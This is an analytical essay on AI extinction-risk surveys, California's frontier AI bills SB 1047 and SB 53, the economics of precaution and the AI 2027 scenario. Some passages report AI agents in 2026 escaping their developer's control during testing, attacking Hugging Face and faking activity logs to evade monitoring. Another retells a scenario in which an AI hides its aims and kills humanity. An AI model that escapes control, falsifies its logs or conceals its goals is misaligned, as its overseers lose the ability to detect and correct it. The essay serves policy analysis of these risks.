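The results range from less than half a percent to 62%, in good part because these people were answering very different questions.

### Why the figures differ

Experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament rose from 3% to 12% when only the event changed, from extinction to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or an economic loss of $100 billion. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, and the economic loss need not kill anyone. A headline that experts see a better than 10% chance of "catastrophe" within five years would be accurate, but most readers would misunderstand it.

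Even the AI Impacts question covers more than the danger in the 2023 statement, because it asks about disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts admits that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction alone, and thinks the share may be small. The summit survey has the same problem. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The summit question also didn't mention AI, so its median of 25% includes nuclear war, engineered plagues and any other cause. Quoting that figure as a p(doom) overstates what the attendees said about AI, though most of them presumably had AI in mind.

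Self-selection matters at least as much. People who attend a summit on preventing human extinction usually already take the risk seriously. The audience at a public event at Harvard was also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. Some of the gap may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, or from an added condition that AI development continue unimpeded. But a tenfold difference on nearly the same question is a reason to be wary of polls of people who chose to attend an event.

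The AI Impacts survey has attracted the same suspicion. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the results would overstate researchers' pessimism.

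AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the objection that sceptics stayed away. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Some people did stay away because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be 10% of non-respondents. Suppose they would all have put the risk at zero. About 85% of the researchers never replied, so this adds 8.5 zeros for every hundred people invited. If the other non-respondents resembled those who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. Sceptics would have had to stay away in much larger numbers to change the median.

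The choice between a median and a mean also matters more than people usually notice. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 17%, which is close to the pattern in the real survey. The median is the middle researcher's answer, but someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should act on the mean. Both figures are accurate, so people can play down the danger by quoting the median or play it up by quoting the mean.

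Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse and 9% for misinformation. According to Tech Brew (2025), 4,260 researchers took part in the summer of 2024. The response rate was low, at 4% against 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, but the result is believable. It is good evidence that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, though very little evidence of how many think it could happen, so it doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts survey. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought misinformation deserved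 "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Optimists and pessimists also overlap more than the public argument suggests. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to consider two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant. The rapid one is the scenario with superhuman AI from the survey's question about democracy. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The estimates were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100.

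To get a single probability, a reader has to decide how likely each world is. Someone who gives the rapid world a 25% chance and the slow world 75%, ignoring everything in between, should put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. Someone who reverses those odds should say 8%. So two people can agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give p(doom)s that differ by a factor of two. By the end of 2026 the slow world already looked unlikely, which makes its 2% figure less relevant than the figure for the rapid world.

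The panel also disagreed about what would count as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated war and disease as separate dangers. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a virus that he could probably have made anyway, it is far from obvious whether the deaths should be attributed to AI.

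### Whether the numbers measure anything but mood

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this care is wasted, because a p(doom) mostly expresses a feeling when there are no past cases, tested theory or record of scored forecasts to base it on. The surveys allow a partial test of this claim.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between two AI Impacts surveys of researchers, and changed how most people thought about AI. Researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome stayed at 5%, as it had been since 2016. This counts against the idea that researchers were just reporting how frightened they felt, because that probability should then have changed with the mood.

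The stability may have a less flattering explanation, however. People may write "five percent" when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the figure stays the same because it was never really an estimate. AI Impacts provides some evidence for this. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". Those who chose that option or the next one up, "a little", also had a median of 5%. AI Impacts rightly concludes from this that people with a strong prior concern about AI didn't produce the headline result. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as people who have studied it, studying it may not have contributed much to the answer.

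The answers were also inconsistent between groups of researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. No individual contradicted himself, since each group saw only one version, but the pattern suggests that people give a higher probability when the question includes a vivid cause.

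The way a question is asked can greatly change the probabilities people give. In work connected with the 2022 tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave a group some examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given when the question asked for a percentage. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who really meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% rather than to 5%. The point about rounding is a good one, but it doesn't explain why a few examples of rare events should matter so much to anyone with a settled opinion.

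Agreement between sources can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answer language models gave when researchers asked them the AI Impacts question word for word. The models learn from text, and the text of recent years is full of people saying 5%, 10% and 20%, so their answer is not an independent estimate or an admission of danger. Human respondents read the same articles, so their answers aren't independent either. Where a p(doom) has become a sign of allegiance, it may mostly show which side someone is on. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with name-calling in both directions.

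The 2026 panel's answers, however, rise with the length of time and the speed of AI progress, as estimates should. The forecasters gave reasons for this, mainly that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. This consistency is only weak evidence that the answers express more than a mood, since anyone who understands the question will give a higher number for 2100 than for 2050.

The panel also forecast smaller disasters, and those forecasts can be scored within the forecasters' lifetimes. Experts gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. This implies a probability of about 15% by 2031. Superforecasters gave the 2050 event a slightly higher chance, 70%, although in 2022 they had rated extinction much less likely than experts did. In a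 few years it will be possible to see who underestimated moderate harms, much as it is already possible to check dated forecasts of AI progress such as *AI 2027*. Skill at predicting smaller disasters may not carry over to predicting extinction, but a record of it would be better than no record at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should take the difference between 3% and 8% seriously. But before these surveys, many people claimed that hardly anyone who worked on AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. It would be false even if the true probability of extinction were one in a million, because the claim is about what researchers believe. AI Impacts makes this its main defence of the survey, and cautions against treating the forecasts as reliable.

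### Whether one can refuse to give a number

AI Impacts also answers people who reject these estimates by arguing that every policy already relies on some guess about the future. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Judged by expected loss, the measure is worth its price if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that considers the measure and turns it down is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has named a figure.

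This is a good argument against people who think that declining to estimate a risk commits them to nothing, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Turning down the measure implies only an upper limit on the risk, and only for a government that accepts the other figures. Officials may have refused because they doubted that the measure would work or wanted to spend the money on hospitals. The argument also doesn't make anyone's guess accurate, since someone forced to bet on a horse they know nothing about implies odds too.

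Narayanan and Kapoor's solution is to choose policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible. This works well for measures with few drawbacks and other benefits, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents. It does not help with measures that have large drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development, which would delay medical advances and much else. It is hard to see how anyone could decide for or against such a pause without some view of how likely extinction is.

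Deciding how to act on a risk often requires comparing its probability with a threshold rather than knowing the exact figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a 2026 survey that asked national security practitioners to compare the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI with their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in the field. In response, 61% thought the chance had reached or passed their threshold. Two people could give that answer with different numbers in mind, but the answer might be all one needs to know when deciding whether to keep pushing. The survey closed before the incidents of 2026 in which companies lost control of their models.

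Surveys can also ask people what they want instead of asking for probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a fringe is uneasy. But nobody can derive a p(doom) from it, since a respondent might want to slow down because he expects extinction or because he expects to lose his job.

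### The charge of distraction

Many of the statement's critics would have objected to it whatever the probability. They think that talk of extinction draws effort away from harms that AI is causing now. For this to be a good argument, four things have to be true:

1. The attention, money and political time available for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a substantial share of them.
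3. Without that talk, much of this share would go to present harms.
4. What the present harms lose is worth more than what the extinction warnings achieve.

Calo defends the first of these well. People often ask why we can't deal with both kinds of danger at once, and he answers that in theory we can, but money and attention are finite. He adds that the signatories seemed to recognise this when they said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a "priority". That is a fair point, because making one thing a priority means letting something else wait.

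Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument differently, as a claim that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little evidence that it causes any of these. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers. And in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from large models, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if the distraction argument were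 right.

The paper also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, grew or held steady, and that organisations working on it continued to receive funding. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it may not be surprising that the paper rejects the charge. The governor's signatures can still be checked in the public record.

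Most of this evidence shows only that attention to present harms didn't fall, while the critics claim that it would have been higher without the statement. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles a month on AI's present harms before the statement, and 150 afterwards, along with 100 new ones about extinction. Without the statement, coverage of present harms might have reached 250 articles if editors had used all the space for bias and surveillance, or stayed at 100 if the extinction articles were what made readers interested in AI. Article counts alone can't establish which would have happened.

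In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They had registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis later. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern.

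This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightened readers forget about bias and misinformation. The London survey is consistent with this evidence, since 3% of AI researchers named extinction as their greatest worry in 2024. That share should have been higher if a year of extinction headlines had dominated their thinking.

However, a survey participant can be very concerned about both extinction and deepfakes, so an experiment that measures concern is unlikely to find much competition between them. A closer test of the charge would make participants choose, for example by having each divide $100 between a group that tries to prevent AI takeover and one that helps people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

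Funding is especially hard to judge because it depends on what each donor would have done otherwise. A foundation that pays for research on AI takeover might otherwise have paid for research on biased algorithms, but it might equally have paid for pandemic prevention, in which case the people harmed by algorithms have lost nothing. Finding out would require tracking particular donors from before 2023 to see which grants shrank as grants for takeover research grew. The charge of distraction is more plausible for government research budgets, which are closer to a fixed sum.

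The critics' best argument is probably about lawmakers' time, since a committee can hold only so many hearings and a minister can host only so many summits. The British summit of 2023 concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by pointing out that climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison is reasonable, but someone who cares about habitat loss might well see that focus as a problem too. But the executive order on AI that President Biden signed just before the summit dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, so at least one government managed to work on these problems as well as extreme risks.

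How much the two causes compete also depends on the remedy. Outside inspectors who test models before release can check for both bias and dangerous abilities. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some remedies help only one cause. Removing biased and abusive material from training data makes sense for someone worried about discrimination, but it may do nothing to stop a more capable system from pursuing the wrong goals.

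Perfect records of where the money and hours went would not settle the last of the four premises, which depends on the probability of extinction. If that probability is one in a million, most of the attention the risk has received since 2023 was probably a waste, and it left people with real and present grievances worse off. If the probability is 5%, they have much less reason to complain that the subject gets attention. Calo thought the risk was low, and the signatories thought it deserved priority alongside nuclear war, so they would have disagreed about what counts as a distraction even if they had agreed about where the money and hours went.

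## California's frontier AI bills: how much precaution a small probability justifies

In 2024 California's legislature debated a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against disasters that had not happened yet. Opponents called the dangers imaginary, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He signed a weaker one in 2025, which the OpenAI incidents of 2026 soon tested.

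### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It could also apply to companies that spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. A start-up building an app on someone else's model would usually have had no duties under the bill.

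The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

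Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and protected employees who told the state about dangers.

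A legislator who dismissed warnings of human extinction could still have supported SB 1047 out of worry about an attack on the power grid. The bill's threshold of $500 million in damage is less than many hurricanes cause.

### The charge of science fiction and the veto

In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some technology executives called them "science fiction". The critics were right that the evidence was limited, since no AI system had come close to causing critical harm. But any disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, whether it is likely or absurd. Much of the bill also consisted of tests and reports, which are a way to find out whether a hypothetical danger is real.

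Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without accusing Wiener of alarmism. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve. He objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model for something risky.

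These objections are to the proposed remedy, so someone with a very high p(doom) could share them. The objection about size looks somewhat weaker now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 ran on experimental models from one of the largest AI companies. Newsom may still prove right about smaller models as the cost of a given ability falls.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), relies on companies to manage the danger and report it to the state. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. One of the catastrophes in the law's definition involves a model "evading the control of its frontier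 developer or user", a scenario some had called science fiction.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for large companies |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or in most cases $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
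| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have limited the fine for a first violation to about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered. SB 53's limit was also $10 million until late amendments cut it to $1 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that TechNet, a trade group, was still asking for changes at that stage.

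### What has happened under SB 53

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Fortune, 2026).

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much harder test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. On that reading, the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about it.

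This follows fairly naturally from the law's wording. SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and their test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the attack, but the state's officials didn't read the law that way.

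That is a serious defect in a law meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as sparing policymakers the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The law cannot do this if companies only have to report a loss of control after somebody gets hurt. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable under European law, though future incidents may not be.

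Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right about reporting. The vetoed bill defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition didn't require an injury, but OpenAI would no doubt have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down, but nobody noticed them for weeks. The bill's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk would have exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", which is when the agents escaped. Yearly audits might have helped if an auditor had noticed how weak the monitoring was.

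Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved his side right and its critics wrong. The incident does refute anyone who thought AI agents could not escape a developer's control. But the harm was nowhere near mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so critics who accepted that agents could escape but doubted they would do that much harm have not yet been proved wrong. Two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, say they don't regret it. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead, although the United States still has no comprehensive AI law.

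OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also covered the request. The request will look like regulatory capture to people who already suspect the company's motives.

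The state also turned to the courts. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI on 29 September. It had sued the company by mid-November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

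Opponents of special AI laws could find some support in this, because ordinary law gave the state a way to sue. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and the attorney general complains that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the incidents. SB 1047's audits and 72-hour reports would have given the state some of that information without a lawsuit.

### When precaution pays

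The main defence of acting on an unlikely danger is a comparison of expected losses. A precaution is worth taking when

(probability without it − probability with it) × loss > cost.

The size of a risk matters only because it limits how much risk a measure can remove. A small risk may justify quite a lot of spending if someone can cheaply eliminate it, but there is no reason to spend anything on a large risk that nobody can reduce.

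Economists compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and American regulators use values around that size or a little higher. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. This figure is conservative because it leaves out foreigners and future generations.

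Now suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, and a safety law would remove one hundredth of that risk, taking it from 5% to 4.95%. The law would be worth up to 0.0005 × $3.4 quadrillion, or $1.7 trillion. The answer changes enormously with the assumptions:

| Risk without the law | Share of the risk removed | American deaths if the disaster happens | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 340 million | $1.7 trillion |
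| 0.4% | 1% | 340 million | $136 billion |
| 5% | 0.01% | 340 million | $17 billion |
| 5% | 1% | 50 | $250,000 |
| One in a billion | 1% | 340 million | $34,000 |

In 2023, the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI at 5%. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.4%. Either figure would justify a great deal of precaution if it worked. At a 5% risk, a law that cost the whole economy $1 billion would pay for itself by removing 1/170,000 of the danger.

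The row with 50 deaths roughly matches the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophe. A disaster of that size justifies very little spending on a measure that barely reduces its probability. Supporters of such laws who prefer not to talk about extinction need to argue either that the disasters could be much larger or that the measures would be much more effective.

The rule also works best for small changes in risk. Most people who pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death don't have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death. Likewise, nobody could pay the $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, but the figure makes sense as a way to price a small reduction in risk.

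### How much Charles Jones would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked through the same question more carefully in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He began by estimating that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so he asked whether reducing its risk deserves a comparable effort.

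If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, people should be willing to spend 5 to 10% of their income every year to prevent it, provided the money would remove the risk completely.

That proviso is unrealistic, so Jones built a model in which spending reduces the risk only partly and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The best amount to spend depends on the size of the risk, how soon it arrives and how much the spending reduces it. He also assumed that people care only about their own survival, not about future generations. Even so, he concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified, or about $300 billion for the United States.

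His result is a strong answer to people who think that concern about extinction depends on exotic ethics or on trillions of unborn people, because it requires only ordinary selfishness. The figure for how well the money works is much weaker, because nobody has measured how far a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of extinction. It is also hard to see what a government could usefully buy with $300 billion a year when, as Cotra pointed out, researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. America's response to Covid shows what people did in a frightening year, which is not always what they should have done. These objections matter little for a law like SB 1047, since an audit costs a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

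### Fat tails and unknown probabilities

A disaster could be of many sizes, though the calculation so far has assumed only one. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change why the largest can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which comes to 10,000 expected deaths. If a disaster ten times as bad is twenty times less likely, it adds only 5,000 expected deaths. But if it is only five times less likely, it adds 20,000. If the same pattern continues, a disaster ten times worse again adds 40,000, and the worst cases soon matter more than all the others combined. Economists call this kind of distribution fat-tailed.

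Weitzman argued that when people know little about how bad things could get, their uncertainty gives the distribution of possible losses a fat tail. Under some assumptions, the expected loss then has no upper limit, and the amount worth paying to avoid it depends mostly on where one chooses to cap the loss. William Nordhaus, a fellow climate economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions, including strong assumptions about how much people would suffer as they approached total ruin.

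If only living people count, the death toll from an AI disaster can't exceed the world's population, but the distribution still looks fat-tailed below that cap. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, yet in the 2022 forecasting tournament experts rated it a quarter as likely and superforecasters a fifth as likely. If those estimates are even roughly right, a policymaker who plans for the most likely outcome is ignoring most of the expected deaths.

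Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such probability estimates don't mean anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered what officials should do when they can't assign probabilities at all, in work that includes *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He argues that they may sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad, a rule called maximin. His conditions are that the worst outcome should be truly terrible, and that avoiding it should not cost too much or create dangers of its own.

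Maximin is absurd without these conditions, because someone who always avoided the worst conceivable outcome would never cross a road. With them, it is a fairly good defence of SB 1047, whose plans and audits were cheap compared with the harms the bill described. It is a poor defence of a long worldwide pause, which would be expensive and might create serious dangers.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics often call the case for precaution a "Pascal's mugging". Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the problem in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a more memorable version. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however low a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that giving up the wallet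 has the higher expected value, so Pascal hands it over.

This reasoning is clearly flawed, though philosophers disagree about why. One reasonable reply is that a bigger promise needs better evidence, so the probability assigned to it should fall as the reward rises. Another is that nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so any calculation that depends on the difference is worthless.

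At a probability of one in a billion, the objection is very strong against arguments about AI that count future generations. If only people now alive count, that risk means eight expected deaths worldwide, and the rule justifies almost no precaution. But Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live if the Earth remains habitable for another billion years. A one in a billion chance of losing them comes to 10 million expected deaths, and with a larger imagined future the same argument could justify spending everything we have on a danger that almost certainly doesn't exist.

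The Pascal's mugging objection fails when the probability is 5%. Nobody objects when a surgeon warns a patient of a one in twenty chance of dying on the operating table. A critic may well think that 5% is far too high, but that is a disagreement about the evidence for the number, which the comparison to a mugging does not address.

A subtler version of the objection does apply at 5%. Even if the total risk is large, a single law might reduce it by only one in a few million, which may seem too small a chance of making a difference to justify acting. People still act on chances that small all the time. A seat belt is very unlikely to save someone's life on a particular drive, but over millions of drives seat belts save many lives. The benefits of safety laws can add up in the same way, if the laws work.

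### What precaution can cost

Delaying advanced AI can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of these deaths, through better medicine for example, a one-year delay would result in 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the world's 8 billion people. The delay would save lives overall only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

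If the risk is 5%, the year of delay has to remove 1.5% of that risk to be worthwhile, which seems possible if researchers use the time well. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4%, it has to remove nearly a fifth, which would be difficult. At one in a billion, the delay could save at most eight expected lives, far too few to justify it. The benefits of AI are therefore a decisive objection to delay when the risk is tiny, and a serious one across much of the range of estimates that informed people defend.

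The objection depends on how much delay a measure causes. SB 1047 could have stopped the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it mostly would have required companies to make plans and check them. Its opponents sometimes argued as though it were a moratorium.

Precaution can also create serious dangers. A country that slows down might let a less careful government build the most powerful AI first. Delaying a model might mean it isn't available to help stop a pandemic. Rules that limit access to the strongest models can concentrate power, as Davidson and colleagues warned. Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle forbidding anything that might be dangerous also forbids most precautions. These dangers have to be weighed against a 5% risk of extinction, but almost any of them is larger than a one-in-a-billion risk.

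At a 5% risk of extinction, the hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what a given measure would do. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of removing one hundredth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, perhaps by creating the false sense of security that Newsom feared. On average it removes a fifth as much risk as its supporters hope, so its value falls from $1.7 trillion to $340 billion. If the chances are 50–50, its expected value is zero, and making extinction sound worse doesn't change that, because it increases the harm the law might do as much as the good.

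This is a good reason to begin with measures that are unlikely to backfire and that help people learn what works. Prompt reports of near misses are about the best example. They put little burden on a company and don't delay any cures. Ziosi likewise wants California to ensure that companies report enough information on serious incidents. The simplest way to improve SB 53 would be to require a report whenever a company loses control of its agents, even if no one has been hurt.

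## AI 2027: a dated forecast checked against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is easier to check than a p(doom) because its predictions have dates. It describes, almost month by month, how the AI assistants of 2025 could lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. He had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported.

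### The story and its two endings

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research, so that it can automate its own work and get ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 its agents do much of the coding. In mid-2026 the Chinese government becomes alarmed and merges the country's AI projects. In early 2027 OpenBrain's agents become better programmers than any human, then better researchers. Each generation builds the next one faster, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

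One of the AIs develops its own aims and hides them. OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues out of fear of China. The AI appears helpful for years, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in its way. Pinker quotes this passage at the start of his attack on AI doomerism. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that obeys. Humanity survives, but a small committee of officials and executives controls the superintelligence, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues warn about.

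The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal year, meaning the single most likely one. But Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and the others' medians were later still, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly four times out of five.

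The most likely year in a forecast can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that superintelligence does not arrive by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without it, many people will say that "AI 2027" predicted superintelligence for that year and was wrong, which will be only partly fair.

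Its detail also makes the story less likely to come true as told. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had wanted it to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, called the scenario unlikely but its basic elements individually plausible, which is consistent because a story can be unlikely as a whole even if each part is likely.

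### How the authors got their dates

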